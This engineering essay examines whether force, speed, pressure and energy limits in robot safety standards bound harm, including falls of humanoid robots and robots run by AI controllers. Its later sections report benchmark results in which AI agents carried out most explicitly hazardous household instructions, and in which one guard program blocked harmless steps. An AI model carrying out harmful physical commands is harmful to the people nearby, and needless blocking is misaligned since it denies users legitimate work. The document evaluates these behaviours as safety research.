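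These force measurements are approximate. The sensor took only 300 readings a second, so it could miss the peak of an impact that lasts a few milliseconds, and it was rated only up to 500 N. If the true peaks were higher, the 280 N limit would be somewhat safer than it appears from these measurements.

The test was strict in one respect, because even the rig's lighter body part had over four times the 0.6 kg that the standard assumes for a hand. For a robot of about 5 kg, the two-mass formula then gives about 1.8 times the force on a free hand. But the test could also have understated injury. Pig skin is between 1 and 6 mm thick, compared with about 2.3 mm on the back of a human hand, so some samples were probably tougher than human skin. Dead tissue does not bruise, so an impact that left only an imprint might have bruised a living hand. Every blow also landed square on, without the sideways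 slide that makes a knife cut.

Injury depended heavily on which part of the hand was hit. The wedge and sheet injured the claws more than the back of the foot. Kirschner and colleagues estimate that, if imprints are acceptable, a robot could in theory move up to eight times faster if it could predict that it would hit the hand rather than a finger. If it can't predict this, the worst case is hitting a finger.

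Edges are far more dangerous when the body part they hit is trapped. In an earlier experiment, the group dropped the same three objects onto pig claws that could not move away. Impacts at 0.25 m/s and above easily cut the skin, and those that left only imprints mostly involved masses below 4 kg. The masses and speeds that injured a free claw were more than twice as high. An engineer who cannot rule out trapping should not rely on the 0.5 m/s figure.

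Results like these can go straight into a robot's controls. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023) describes the Safe Motion Unit, a program that uses injury data to control how the robot would collide. But the data have to match the object the robot is holding, because a speed that is safe with the wedge may not be safe with the corner.

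### Energy per unit area

Since mass, speed and area all affect the injury, some researchers combine them into the energy delivered per square centimetre of contact. Kirschner and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Povse and colleagues that related this quantity to pain when a robot struck people's forearms. They also think it explains why the wedge and sheet did less damage to the back of the foot, where the same energy was spread over more skin.

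Energy per unit area distinguishes cases that the force test missed. In the mass-and-speed example, both passing tests had an energy of 0.1 J. Spread over 2 cm² of a trapped hand, that is 0.05 J/cm². Over 0.1 cm², it is 1.0 J/cm², which equals the limit for slight injuries in ISO's unpublished draft on contact with machinery and is well above its 0.18 J/cm² limit for pain. The draft excludes sharp edges and corners, so it may not cover a contact this small.

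It still cannot replace a pressure limit. In the spring model, an energy of e per unit area produces an average pressure of

p = √(2ek/A),

so the pressure rises as the area A shrinks, even if e stays the same. At 0.18 J/cm² on tissue of 75 N/mm, the pressure is about 116 N/cm² over 2 cm² and 520 N/cm² over 0.1 cm². Real tissue is softer under a small object, which reduces the difference but probably does not remove it. An engineer who limits energy per unit area therefore still needs a minimum area or a separate pressure test.

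### The 2006 limits on speed, power and force

The first edition of ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2006) set limits that left out quantities that matter. It covered the robot alone, and ISO has since withdrawn it. According to Haddadin and colleagues, it allowed a robot to work with people if the robot met at least one of three conditions: a speed of at most 0.25 m/s at the flange or tool, a dynamic power of at most 80 W, or a static force of at most 150 N.

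Because one condition was enough, each has to bound harm without help from the other two, and none does:

- Speed alone leaves the mass free. At 0.25 m/s, an effective mass of 15 kg hits a trapped hand with 265 N in the simple model, and 100 kg hits it with 685 N.
- Static force alone leaves the speed free. An arm whose motors never push with more than 150 N can still carry 15 kg into the hand at 1 m/s, which gives over 1,000 N.
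- Power alone leaves the force free at low speed. If power means force times speed, 80 W permits a push of 1,600 N at 0.05 m/s. It also leaves out the energy of an arm that is coasting, since the motors then do almost no work.

Requiring robots to meet all three limits would have been better, but still not enough. A force of 150 N at 0.25 m/s amounts to only 37.5 W, so any robot that met the force and speed limits would also have met the power limit. The force and speed limits would still have left out the moving mass and the contact area. The 150 N limit is also above the later limits for sustained force on the hand, abdomen and face.

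Haddadin and colleagues made the opposite criticism, that the figures were unnecessarily restrictive and too crude because they ignored the kind of contact. At a German car-safety test centre, they drove a 14 kg lightweight arm into a crash-test dummy at up to 2 m/s. All the measures of injury to the head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of the best category used for cars. After further tests with heavier industrial robots, they concluded that a robot of any mass moving at up to about 2 m/s does not threaten a head that is free to move, by the usual measures of head injury.

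That finding covers only serious injury. Car makers use these measures to separate life-threatening injuries from lesser ones, usually in crashes at 10 m/s or more. Haddadin and colleagues say that minor injuries need other measures, and they identify clamping by heavy robots as a major source of serious injury. Both criticisms of the 2006 figures are therefore correct. The speed limit was much stricter than needed to prevent serious injury to a head that was free to move, and too loose to protect a hand trapped by a heavy robot.

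The 2011 edition left the numbers to the later ISO/TS 15066 instead of correcting the 2006 figures. In *Safety of Industrial Robots*, Fryman and Matthias (2012) called the data on how the body responds to low loads "still very scant", so the 2006 figures cannot have had much evidence behind them.

### The ceilings for Class I robots

The 2025 edition of Part 1 again has three figures, the Class I ceilings of 10 kg, 250 mm/s and 50 N, but this time a robot must meet all of them. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) explain in *New standards for industrial robots* that the robot must be unable to exceed them even without its safety functions. This helps when an AI controls the robot, because no command or software fault can make the arm exceed them.

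Before testing the worst combination, we have to decide what the 50 N limit covers. Ferraro and colleagues point out that the standard calls for the maximum "clamping" force without clearly defining it, and they take it to mean the steady force on a trapped body part. They are probably right, because if the limit also covered the peak force of an impact, an arm with an effective mass of 5 kg could hit a trapped hand at no more than 0.08 m/s, and the speed ceiling would hardly ever matter.

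An arm with 10 kg of moving parts and no load has an effective mass of 5 kg by the standard's estimate. At 0.25 m/s, it hits a trapped hand with 153 N. If the motors also push with 50 N, the peak force is 211 N. This is within the 280 N limit for brief contact, and the 50 N that remains after the impact is well within the 140 N limit for sustained contact. The three ceilings therefore limit harm fairly well when a blunt, unloaded arm hits a hand.

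BGIA gives the face the same stiffness as the hand but allows an impact of only 90 N there, and the 2016 specification permits no impact to the face. Ferraro and colleagues say that 50 N is below the onset of pain for every part of the body. That force is below the standard's lowest limit, 65 N, but the median volunteer in the Mainz study reported pain at the chewing muscle at 15 N.

Two quantities are unbounded. One is the load, because the 10 kg covers only the arm's moving parts. A 5 kg load doubles the effective mass to 10 kg and raises the peak force on a trapped hand to 272 N, just under the limit. A 6 kg load raises the force above the limit. Many arms this light could not lift that much, but the class does not exclude arms that can.

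Contact area is the bigger omission. The force test uses a small test surface, and Ferraro and colleagues calculate that 50 N over 0.5 cm² gives 100 N/cm², which is below the standard's pressure limits. They also found that the standard gives the minimum test area as 0.5 cm² in one place and 1 cm² in another. Neither minimum applies to a tool, because Part 1 covers the robot without one. With a screwdriver fitted, as in the opening example, the pressure has no upper limit.

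The injury experiments suggest that this matters in practice. An unloaded Class I arm can have an effective mass of around 5 kg and move at 0.25 m/s while staying within all three ceilings. Edged objects began to cut trapped pig claws at roughly these values.

Contact with a robot in this class is therefore not guaranteed to be safe, although IBF Solutions describes the class as meant for very weak robots that, reasonably assessed, pose no significant hazard. Ferraro and colleagues suggest adding other parameters to the criteria so that some low-risk uses would be safe by design. The obvious additions would be a minimum contact area and a maximum load.

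### When separate limits are enough

Separate limits can still work. In the mass-and-speed example, they failed only because the engineer set each one with the other at a harmless value. If the arm has to carry up to 20 kg, a speed limit of 0.11 m/s keeps the calculated force on the trapped hand within 140 N. If it has to reach 0.2 m/s, a mass limit of 6.5 kg keeps the force within the same bound. Either pair of limits bounds the force in the model, whatever the AI controller chooses. On a real robot, the engineer would set the limits from measurements and add the force from the motors.

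Separate limits also have practical advantages. A technician can check a speed limit by measuring speed alone, and a load limit with a scale. A combined limit requires several measurements at the same moment, and an error in one of them, such as a wrongly entered payload, changes what the robot is allowed to do. If the speed limit already assumes the heaviest load, the robot does not need to know what it is carrying, as long as something prevents it from carrying more.

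A fixed speed limit set for the worst case slows the robot even when conditions are safer. An arm limited to 0.11 m/s because it sometimes carries 20 kg must also keep to that speed when its effective mass is 5 kg, although 0.23 m/s would then be acceptable. Allowing for the worst case of each further quantity lowers the limit again. If the robot may also touch the hand with an area as small as 0.5 cm², the pressure limit of 190 N/cm² allows only 95 N, and the speed limit drops to 0.08 m/s. With a 5 kg arm, a blunt surface and a hand that is free to move, the formula would allow 1.4 m/s, about 18 times as much. A robot limited to 0.08 m/s all day may be too slow to be worth installing.

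Some of the lost speed comes from the formula rather than from keeping the limits separate. For the KUKA arm and a trapped hand, the formula allows 0.16 m/s under the sustained limit. In most of the configurations Svarny and colleagues tested, the real arm stayed within the limits at 0.25 m/s or more. Measuring the worst combination can therefore recover some speed, provided the test uses the heaviest load, the worst pose and the smallest contact area.

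The engineer can also choose which quantity to tighten. Peak force is proportional to speed but rises only with the square root of effective mass, so cutting the maximum effective mass to a quarter only doubles the permitted speed. Contact area is often a better place to start, because the permitted speed is proportional to the area as long as pressure is the tighter constraint. Enlarging the smallest edge the robot can present from 0.1 to 0.74 cm², where the force limit takes over, raises the permitted speed more than sevenfold.

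## Following the harm through a sequence of movements

The worst-combination test covers a single contact, but a robot makes thousands of movements in a shift, and each can change the conditions for the next. A sequence of movements can therefore injure someone even if every movement stays within properly tested limits.

### When checking each instant is enough

Suppose the robot makes movements m₁, m₂ and so on, and sᵢ is the situation just before movement mᵢ. Sound limits guarantee that

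harm(mᵢ, sᵢ) ≤ H for every i, as long as each sᵢ is in S,

where S is the set of situations the engineer covered. To conclude that the whole sequence causes no more than H, the engineer needs more than this. No permitted movement may take the person out of S, the effects of separate contacts must not add up, and no movement may set off something worse than the contact itself. Each of these conditions can fail while force, speed, energy and contact area all stay within their limits.

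Some safety software handles sequences of movements by always keeping a verified braking movement available. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes one such program, SARA shield. In every control cycle, it plans the next short piece of movement, followed by a braking movement that ends in a full stop. If it can verify both, the robot carries out the next piece. Otherwise, the robot carries out the last verified braking movement. A robot that starts from a safe stop can therefore always return to one, whatever the AI controller commands.

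This argument holds only if a stopped robot is safe. An arm that stops while pressing someone against a wall is not safe, and neither is a humanoid that falls over when it stops.

### Pushing a hand against a table

For a 15 kg arm, the standard's formula allows 1.35 m/s if the hand it might hit is free to move. Suppose an engineer sets this as the speed limit because workers' hands are normally in open space. The arm moves forward at 0.1 m/s and pushes a hand against the side of a table. The peak force is about 21 N, which hardly anyone would mind. The arm then backs off and tries again at 1.35 m/s. If the hand is still against the table, it can no longer recoil, and the standard's model gives about 1,430 N, five times the limit for brief contact.

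The robot's speed record would look normal. The slow push changed which limit should apply, but the safety controller kept using the old one.

A single movement can do the same. After the arm hits a free hand at 1.35 m/s, they move on together at about 1.29 m/s. They would reach a wall 10 cm behind the hand in less than 0.08 seconds, about half the reaction time that Parma and colleagues assumed for their filter. With the same reaction time and braking, the arm needs about 57 cm to stop. Pinning the hand against the wall at 1.29 m/s would produce a force of nearly 1,370 N.

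The collision may also knock the person's hand ahead of the robot arm. If the collision loses little energy, the hand leaves at almost twice the robot arm's speed, about 2.6 m/s. In the spring model, a 0.6 kg hand that hits a wall at this speed takes about 550 N, roughly twice the limit, even though the robot arm never touches it again. This figure is only a rough guide because the rest of the person's arm would change it.

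An analysis that examines each movement separately and assumes the hand is free every time will miss these cases. It is better to start from the places where trapping could occur, by checking whether the gap between the robot and each table, wall or fixture can become smaller than a body part. Wherever it can, the speed limit for a trapped body part applies, regardless of how the body part got there. For this arm and a hand, that limit is 0.26 or 0.13 m/s. Zanella and colleagues point out that a speed chosen for a trapped body part also protects one that can recoil. Moving the table out of reach removes the hazard without slowing the robot.

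SARA shield tries to keep the higher speed where trapping is impossible. It predicts all the places that the robot and the person could occupy during the planned movement and the braking that follows. It treats a contact as free only if it can rule out trapping in one of these ways:

- The body part cannot reach the surface in time.
- The gap between the robot and the surface stays wider than the body part, with 95th-percentile body measurements used for the width.
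- Every point on that part of the robot is moving away from the surface.

Checking only the point nearest the surface would not be enough for the last of these, because a rotating arm's nearest point can move away from a table while another point on the arm swings towards it.

The program repeats the check in every cycle, so it does not need to predict that a push will trap a hand. The stricter energy limit applies once the hand is close to the table. But the check covers only the surfaces in its model, and the framework assumes that these cannot move. If someone parked a heavy trolley next to the robot, the check would not account for it until someone added it to the model. The program also assumes that no body part moves faster than 1.6 m/s, but a hand that the arm has just knocked away could exceed this. The program limits only the force of the impact, so the robot needs another function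 to release a hand that it continues to press.

### Two arms closing on one person

Two arms can trap someone in the middle of an empty floor. Take two 15 kg arms that each keep to 0.13 m/s, the strictest speed for a hand trapped against a bench. If they close on a hand from opposite sides, each arm replaces the bench for the other, but a bench does not move towards the hand. The arms approach each other at 2v, and their reduced mass is half the mass m of one arm. If we ignore the small mass of the hand, the peak force is

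F = 2v√(mk/2) = √2 × v√(mk).

The force is about 200 N, compared with the 140 N that each arm would produce against a bench. Both arms stay within a limit that was correct for each alone. If each arm moved at 1.35 m/s, the force would be about 2,000 N.

To keep the force within 140 N, the arms may approach each other at no more than 0.19 m/s, or 0.09 m/s each. Because this closing speed depends on both arms, a safety controller that has data only on its own arm's speed can enforce the limit only by assuming that the other arm is always moving towards it at full speed.

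Steady forces do not add up in this way. Two arms that push on the hand from opposite sides with 50 N each squeeze it with 50 N, just as one arm would if it pressed the hand against a bench with that force. The second arm is dangerous because it can stop the person from being pushed aside, so the first arm's push compresses them instead. If both arms detect the contact and lock their brakes, the person stays trapped.

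An engineer can find these cases by listing every pair of moving parts, including pairs on the same robot, that can approach each other with room for a body part between them. SARA shield checks pairs on the same robot by treating one part as fixed and measuring the other's movement relative to it. It leaves out pairs that cannot trap anyone given the robot's shape or the range of its joints.

The list should also allow for several body parts at once. Suppose a robot leaves a 5 cm gap above a table. One hand 3 cm thick fits in the gap, but two stacked hands do not. SARA shield handles this by treating body parts that could touch as one larger part, even if they belong to different people.

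The simplest remedy with two robots is to keep their working areas far enough apart that nobody can be caught between them. If they must share a space, an interlock can let only one of them move in it at a time. Both robots should also back away after a contact, or at least let a person push them back by hand. Someone has to be responsible for the pair, because each supplier may correctly report that its own robot stays within its limits even if the two together could trap a person.

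### Repeated blows and long pressure

The standard's limits for brief and sustained contact do not depend on how often contact occurs. The sustained limit is also the same for a one-second push and a one-hour push.

The experiments behind the limits measured the effect of a single load. In the Fraunhofer tests, volunteers had at least 45 seconds to recover between sustained loads on the same spot, so that one load would not affect the response to the next. They had only about 5 seconds between impacts. The researchers considered this acceptable because earlier studies gave no clear evidence that such short gaps change the pain threshold. On most of the body, they raised the pendulum's speed in steps of 0.05 m/s up to 1.25 m/s, so one series could contain at most about 25 impacts, nearly all below the pain threshold.

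None of those volunteers was injured, which is reassuring about a couple of dozen blows but of little help in judging a robot that knocks the same forearm every 10 seconds, or 2,880 times in an eight-hour shift. Bruises appeared in the Mainz study only in later rounds, which is weak evidence that repetition makes injury more likely.

The robot standard has no equivalent of the once-a-day condition in ISO's unpublished draft on contact with machinery. It allows 280 N for a brief blow to the hand, no matter how often such blows occur.

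There is even less evidence on duration. The force in the Mainz tests rose quickly enough that a volunteer who reported pain at 58 N, the median for the finger pad, had been under load for only 12 to 29 seconds. Fraunhofer's probe advanced 1 mm per second, so its loads also lasted only seconds. The "sustained" limits are therefore almost no guide to what happens to a hand pinned for an hour.

Much lower pressures can injure if they last long enough. Bedsores develop when a person's own weight squeezes the small blood vessels in one patch of skin for hours and the tissue runs short of oxygen. A 75 kg person lying on 3,000 cm² of skin puts an average pressure of about 0.25 N/cm² on it, though much more under the hips and heels. The standard allows a sustained peak of 190 N/cm² on the back of the hand. An average and a peak are not directly comparable, but the gap is so large that no limit based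 on the onset of pain can be assumed to protect someone over several hours. This matters for any robot that lifts or supports people, because a patient with no feeling in their legs may not notice the pressure, whereas a healthy worker will normally pull away or call for help.

To find these hazards, the engineer has to ask how often each contact could recur, how long it could last and what the robot does after an unexpected touch. The robot's response is especially important with an AI controller, which may try again if it treats a blocked movement as a failed attempt. Rustler and colleagues' packing robot saved time by continuing through light touches, but this also lets it touch someone repeatedly.

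A timer and a counter in the safety controller would remove most of the problem. The timer can make the arm release any unexpected pressure after half a second. The counter can stop the robot after one or a few contacts until a person has checked what happened and restarted it. It should count every contact, because a robot can seldom detect whether it has hit the same person in the same place. Tasks that need continuous contact, such as supporting a limb, instead require limits based on medical evidence about prolonged pressure.

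### Energy that the motors did not supply

Energy limits apply to the robot's own movement, but a small push can release far more energy than the robot puts in. An object of mass m that falls a height h releases energy mgh, where g is 9.81 m/s².

| Event | Energy (J) | Compared with the permitted hand contact |
|---|---|---|
| Energy stored in the hand at the 280 N limit | 0.52 | 1 |
| A 5 kg load drops 1.5 m | 74 | about 140 times |
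| A 65 kg humanoid falls, its centre of mass dropping 0.8 m | 510 | about 1,000 times |
| A 75 kg person falls, their centre of mass dropping 0.9 m | 660 | about 1,300 times |

These figures are the energy available, but the injury depends on where that energy goes. Someone who falls absorbs part of it with their muscles and spreads the rest over a large area. If their head hits the edge of a step, a small share of the energy is enough to cause a serious injury.

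It takes surprisingly little force to start a fall. Treat a standing person as a rigid 75 kg body whose centre of mass is 0.9 m up and 10 cm behind the front edge of their feet. A steady push at a shoulder height of 1.4 m starts to tip them at

F = 75 × 9.81 × 0.1 / 1.4 ≈ 53 N.

The standard allows 210 N of sustained force on the shoulder joint. Tipping the body past its balance point takes about 4 J of work, and the fall then releases some 660 J. Most people would stay upright by leaning into the push or taking a step. Someone on a ladder or with a box behind their heels may be unable to step, and a frail person may step too late.

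This push would pass a contact test, because the measuring device cannot fall over. A lower force limit would not solve the problem, because a robot can trip someone just by blocking their foot. The effective measures are to keep the robot away from stairs, ladders, platform edges and people who cannot step back, and to keep its base out of places where people might trip over it.

Objects can be dangerous in ways that the contact limits do not cover at all:

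- **Hot objects.** A quarter of a litre of coffee at 80 °C gives up about 45,000 J as it cools to body temperature. An arm can tip the cup over with less than a newton.
- **Sharp objects.** A 0.2 kg knife that slides off a bench 0.9 m high has less than 2 J when it reaches the floor, but it may deliver this through its point.
- **Supporting objects.** A prop under a raised machine cover holds back the energy of the whole cover. A robot that pulls the prop away may never touch the person underneath, so no contact limit applies.

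Stopping the robot can release energy. *An Overview of Robotic Grippers* (2023) suggests that a gripper should not change state when it loses power, because dropping a heavy or sharp object during an emergency stop could hurt someone. But a gripper that holds on without power will also hold on to a trapped finger, so it needs a manual release.

To find such hazards, the engineer can list everything within the robot's reach that stores energy, including raised loads, springs, compressed gas, hot liquids and people standing above floor level. The engineer can then identify what restrains the energy in each case and check whether any permitted movement, or a loss of power, could remove that restraint. The most reliable remedy is to remove the hazard, for example by carrying loads low, putting lids on hot liquids or bolting props in place. If that is impossible, people have to stay out of the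 area where the energy would go.

### Humanoids that fall when they stop

A robot arm bolted to the floor usually stays where it is when its power goes off and its brakes lock, but a walking humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. RPTU's *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a German university's project description, explains that suddenly braking the joints would turn such a robot into a standing pendulum, which would fall uncontrollably. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

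Simple mechanics supports this. If a robot 1.75 m tall tips over like a stiff, uniform rod of length L with its feet in place, its head reaches the floor at

v = √(3gL) ≈ 7.2 m/s.

That is more than five times the speed allowed for the arm in the earlier example. A safety controller cannot enforce a speed limit at this point because the motors are off and gravity is driving the movement.

Zanella and colleagues remark that a robot could trivially meet the safety standards if its owner kept it switched off, but switching off a standing humanoid is itself hazardous.

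Agility Robotics, an American company, makes Digit, a humanoid robot that carries bins in factories and warehouses. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, it added an external safety controller to an early Digit, but this created a new hazard because the robot would fall if communication failed. Agility later put a safety controller on board and added a controlled stop, in which the robot comes to rest before its power is cut. It still kept its robots behind barriers because their movement and balance posed risks to people nearby.

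In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed to work near people without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot uses sensors and AI to recognise when people are close, and can then stop or sit down. Sitting lowers its centre of mass, which removes much of the energy that a fall could release. But Digit 5 can carry about 23 kg, up from 16 kg for its predecessor, and a 23 kg load held 1 m up adds about 220 J to that energy. The article describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels.

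Agility relies on keeping the robot at a safe distance from people rather than on force limits for contact. The distance has to allow for a fall, because a robot 1.75 m tall can land on someone 1.75 m from its feet, or further away if it stumbles first or has its arms stretched out. In Tech Briefs, Wise, an industry specialist, also points out that avoiding contact is an awkward safety principle for a machine that is valuable because it can touch things. The robot can still handle boxes while keeping away from people, but it cannot hand someone a box from 2 m away.

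Another option is to make the collapse slower. According to Rainbow Robotics' manual for its RBQ walking robot, the emergency stop button puts all joints into high damping. The joints then resist movement, which should let the robot sink instead of dropping, but they no longer accept commands, so nobody can steer it as it sinks. The manual gives a stopping distance of up to about 1 m on flat ground, and more on slopes.

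A hazard analysis for a humanoid therefore has to work out where the robot's weight will go after every kind of stop and failure, including a flat battery, a lost connection and a slip. Sitting and damping reduce the danger in a planned stop, but neither can be relied on if a foot slips or a motor fails mid-step, so only keeping people out of the robot's falling range removes the hazard.

### The draft standard for robots that balance

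No ISO safety standard covered these robots in industry when the proposal for one came up for comment in early 2025. According to a notice from the MTA, a British manufacturing association, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, slides from the standards body ASTM, Prather also lists dynamic stability and untrained users among the risks that existing standards do not cover.

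The new standard is ISO 25785-1. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) listed it as a working draft in June 2025 in *Robotics — Part 1* (2025). Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* and gives a three-year timetable, which would mean publication around mid-2028. By June 2026, ISO had begun consulting its committee on a draft. The remaining steps are a wider round of comments and voting, then final approval.

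ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only in workplaces where the public has no access or restricted access, so it will not cover a humanoid in a home or a public show. It also excludes robots if an operator alone controls their speed and direction of travel.

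The draft has two further exclusions that matter for released energy. It leaves out hazards from loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal and acids, and Part 1 covers only the robot, with applications left to a separate Part 2. Once Part 1 appears, manufacturers could have a standard for how a humanoid should stop while installers still lack one for what it may carry and where. Novanta adds that the working group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them, so the standard may not prescribe a particular way of stopping.

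China may set standards for this sooner for some uses. Zhou and Zhang (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, for the Xinhua news agency, that China's industry ministry is seeking comments from 3 to 9 December 2026 on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including one on mechanical safety. They note that humanoids are already moving into elderly care and childcare, where a fall could do the most harm. The standards are still only planned, and the report gives no requirements for falls.

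*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that falls and hardware failures are getting attention, but that key safety standards are not being adapted as fast as the technology is developing.

### Why the standards rely on risk assessment

A defender of the standards can fairly object that nobody claimed the limits cover all this. ISO 10218 requires a risk assessment of the whole application, and a competent assessor should notice the table behind the worker's hand, the second robot and the jug of hot liquid. Force and pressure limits then apply to the contacts that remain after the assessor has dealt with those hazards.

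This is a good defence of the standards, but it relies on the assessment to address harm that the limits alone do not bound. The assessment works best when the assessor can watch the robot's programmed task from beginning to end. With an AI controller, the order of movements may be new each time. The assessor should not have to assume that the controller can foresee the consequences of a sequence.

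The assessment can still work if it examines what the surroundings make possible instead of trying to list sequences of movements. The arm cannot trap a hand against a table it cannot reach, whatever movements the AI controller chooses first. A timer that releases pressure after half a second works the same way in every task. If the robot never lifts a 5 kg load more than 10 cm above the floor, dropping it releases at most about 5 J.

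## Testing what an AI controller does inside the limits

To examine what the surroundings make possible, an assessor has to know what they will be. A robot with a general-purpose AI controller may do tasks, use tools and work in layouts that nobody considered beforehand. How much this matters depends on how much of the protection comes from the safety controller.

### The case that little changes

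The safety controller enforces the same limits whoever or whatever gives the commands. Let π be the AI controller, which turns an observation o into a command, and let f be the safety controller, which turns any command into a permitted movement. If the limits bound harm at H over the situations S, then

harm(f(π(o)), s) ≤ H for every s in S,

whatever π is. The AI controller could be excellent, badly trained or random, and the inequality would still hold. An engineer who has established such a bound does not need to test the model to know that harm stays below H.

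Robotics researchers already separate these two jobs. *RoboColosseum* (2026) evaluates AI models on real robots. Its software checks every planned movement against each joint's range and the distance a joint may move in one step. The same limits apply to general-purpose AI agents and to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *Inspect Robots* (2026), a set of tools for similar tests, also cuts commands back to the arms' operating limits. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes models that reason about safety before acting, with separate low-level systems for jobs such as avoiding collisions. Joint limits are much weaker than the limits an engineer needs near people, because they do not restrict contact area or what the arm is holding.

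The argument also covers sabotage. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how hostile inputs can make a model issue harmful commands. The limits must therefore hold for any command.

### When nobody has fixed the task

The argument is valid, but it covers only the situations in S. Under ISO 10218, the assessor works out those situations from a known application and uses that knowledge to set the limits and to find hazards the limits do not cover.

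Suppose an assessor approves an arm that packs closed boxes with a blunt gripper. Later, a worker asks it in ordinary words to open some returned parcels, and the arm picks up a box cutter. The safety controller still enforces the same speed and force limits, but S never included the blade. The worker's request has changed the application, possibly without anyone noticing. With a conventional robot, somebody would have had to fit the cutter and write a new program, which should have prompted a new assessment.

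Developers are building robots for this kind of use. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that makes a humanoid walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf. A smaller version can learn to control a new two-armed robot, typically from fewer than 200 examples. The tasks can last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

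As with sequences of movements, the assessor can work from the surroundings instead of the task. For the packing arm, a description of the workplace might allow closed parcels of up to 5 kg, no blades or liquids within reach, and no fixed surface close enough to trap a hand. The assessor then checks the worst case that this description allows. The assessment covers any instruction as long as the description stays true, so a new one is needed only when the workplace changes. This method is sound for a factory cell where somebody can control what enters, but it fails if a worker can leave a knife on the bench undetected.

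The method is much harder to apply in a home, where no one can list every object and person the robot might encounter. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests, uses the term "semantic safety" for common-sense constraints that are too numerous to list, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove or giving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. A robot can break either rule without touching anyone, so limits on contact don't prevent these harms. Preventing them depends on what the AI controller does, which can only be found out by testing it.

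### Do safe steps add up to an unsafe whole?

In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the broader claim that individually safe actions can combine into unsafe behaviour. This would matter even in a familiar workplace.

Ma and colleagues argue that every layer of a robot's software can do its job as well as possible while the robot as a whole does something dangerous. One layer interprets the instruction and chooses a goal, a second plans a path to it, and a third drives the motors along the path. Each layer has its own measure of success, such as how well the goal fits the instruction, how short the path is, or how closely the arm follows it. Information is also lost between layers. If someone asks the robot to move a glass carefully, the motor controller may receive only a list of positions.

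This argument is persuasive, but it proves something weaker than the claim. A layer can do well on all three measures and still be unsafe, because none of them includes harm. To show that safe steps add up to harm, the argument would have to start with steps that each satisfy a sound safety limit.

For harm that builds up over time, Ma and colleagues rely on other work, citing *SafeMind* (2025) as showing that single actions can meet their constraints while a long sequence breaks an overall one. *SafeMind* tests AI agents in hazardous scenarios and sorts their failures into four stages, from understanding the task to generating the movements. These tests can reveal bad planning, but they do not measure contact with a person. Ma and colleagues also cite *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025), which is an argument about how developers should demonstrate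 safety. Their survey has no experiment in which a robot kept to sound force and speed limits at every step and still hurt someone.

Ma and colleagues therefore argue for their claim more than they demonstrate it. Still, they claim only that safe steps *can* add up to harm, and the arm that first pushed a hand against a table shows that this is true. A conventionally programmed robot could do the same, so the problem is not specific to AI. The survey does not show how often AI controllers produce such sequences.

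### Hazards of context and order in simulated homes

*RoboSafe* (2025) measured how AI agents handle two kinds of hazard that a limit on single movements would miss. In the first, the context makes an ordinary action dangerous, such as switching on a microwave with a fork inside. In the second, the danger comes from the order of the steps, as when a robot turns on a stove and starts another job without turning it off.

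The researchers tested three agents, all built on the language model GPT-4o, in a simulated home. The tasks came from *SafeAgentBench* (2024), which contains 750 household tasks. Of these, 450 are hazardous, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). The agents ran without protection and with several guard programs that check actions before the robot carries them out. The table gives averages over the three agents for RoboSafe's own guard and for an earlier one, ThinkSafe.

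| Result | No guard | RoboSafe | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tasks carried out | 84.1% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| Long tasks planned safely | 10.0% | 36.7% | 6.0% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 96.2% | 89.0% | 24.1% |

The 84 percent figure is less alarming than it looks because many of the hazardous tasks were explicit instructions to cause harm, such as pouring water on a laptop that was switched on. The figure therefore mostly measures whether an agent obeys a harmful request, not whether it causes harm by accident while doing a sensible task.

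The long tasks come closer to testing whether a sequence of actions is safe. In one, the robot had to turn on a stove and then slice an apple, and a safe plan had to turn the stove off in time. Even with RoboSafe's guard, the agents produced a safe plan for little more than a third of these tasks. Not every failure was a dangerous plan, though. ThinkSafe scored lowest partly because it blocked harmless steps, which kept the agent from finishing.

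These results come from simulation. The researchers tried only two tasks on a real robot, a small desktop arm: swinging a knife about and dropping a wooden cube where a person was lying. Both times, the guard stopped the arm after it had picked up the object. This shows that the software can run on a physical robot, but two demonstrations are too few to establish a failure rate, and the researchers reported no contact forces.

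GPT-4o is also an old model. In October 2026, *Inspect Robots* gave four unsafe instructions to six much newer models. Four of the six models refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. That is a clear improvement on agents that almost never refused, though these four still didn't refuse every time. Refusing a plainly harmful request is also the easier part, because the danger is clear from the instruction itself.

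### Repeating a learned action in a changed layout

In *EnvTrap*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) kept the instructions harmless and changed only the positions of the objects. For example, a robot told to clear a desk might normally be right to remove an item, but if that item is now holding up something heavy, removing it makes the heavy object fall.

The test has 143 scene templates, each with three versions. The first is an ordinary layout. In the second, the usual action causes harm. The third is a control that looks about as unusual as the second but is harmless. Comparing results on the second and third versions shows whether a model fails because of the hazard or because the scene is unfamiliar. The table gives simulation results for five models that control a robot's movements.

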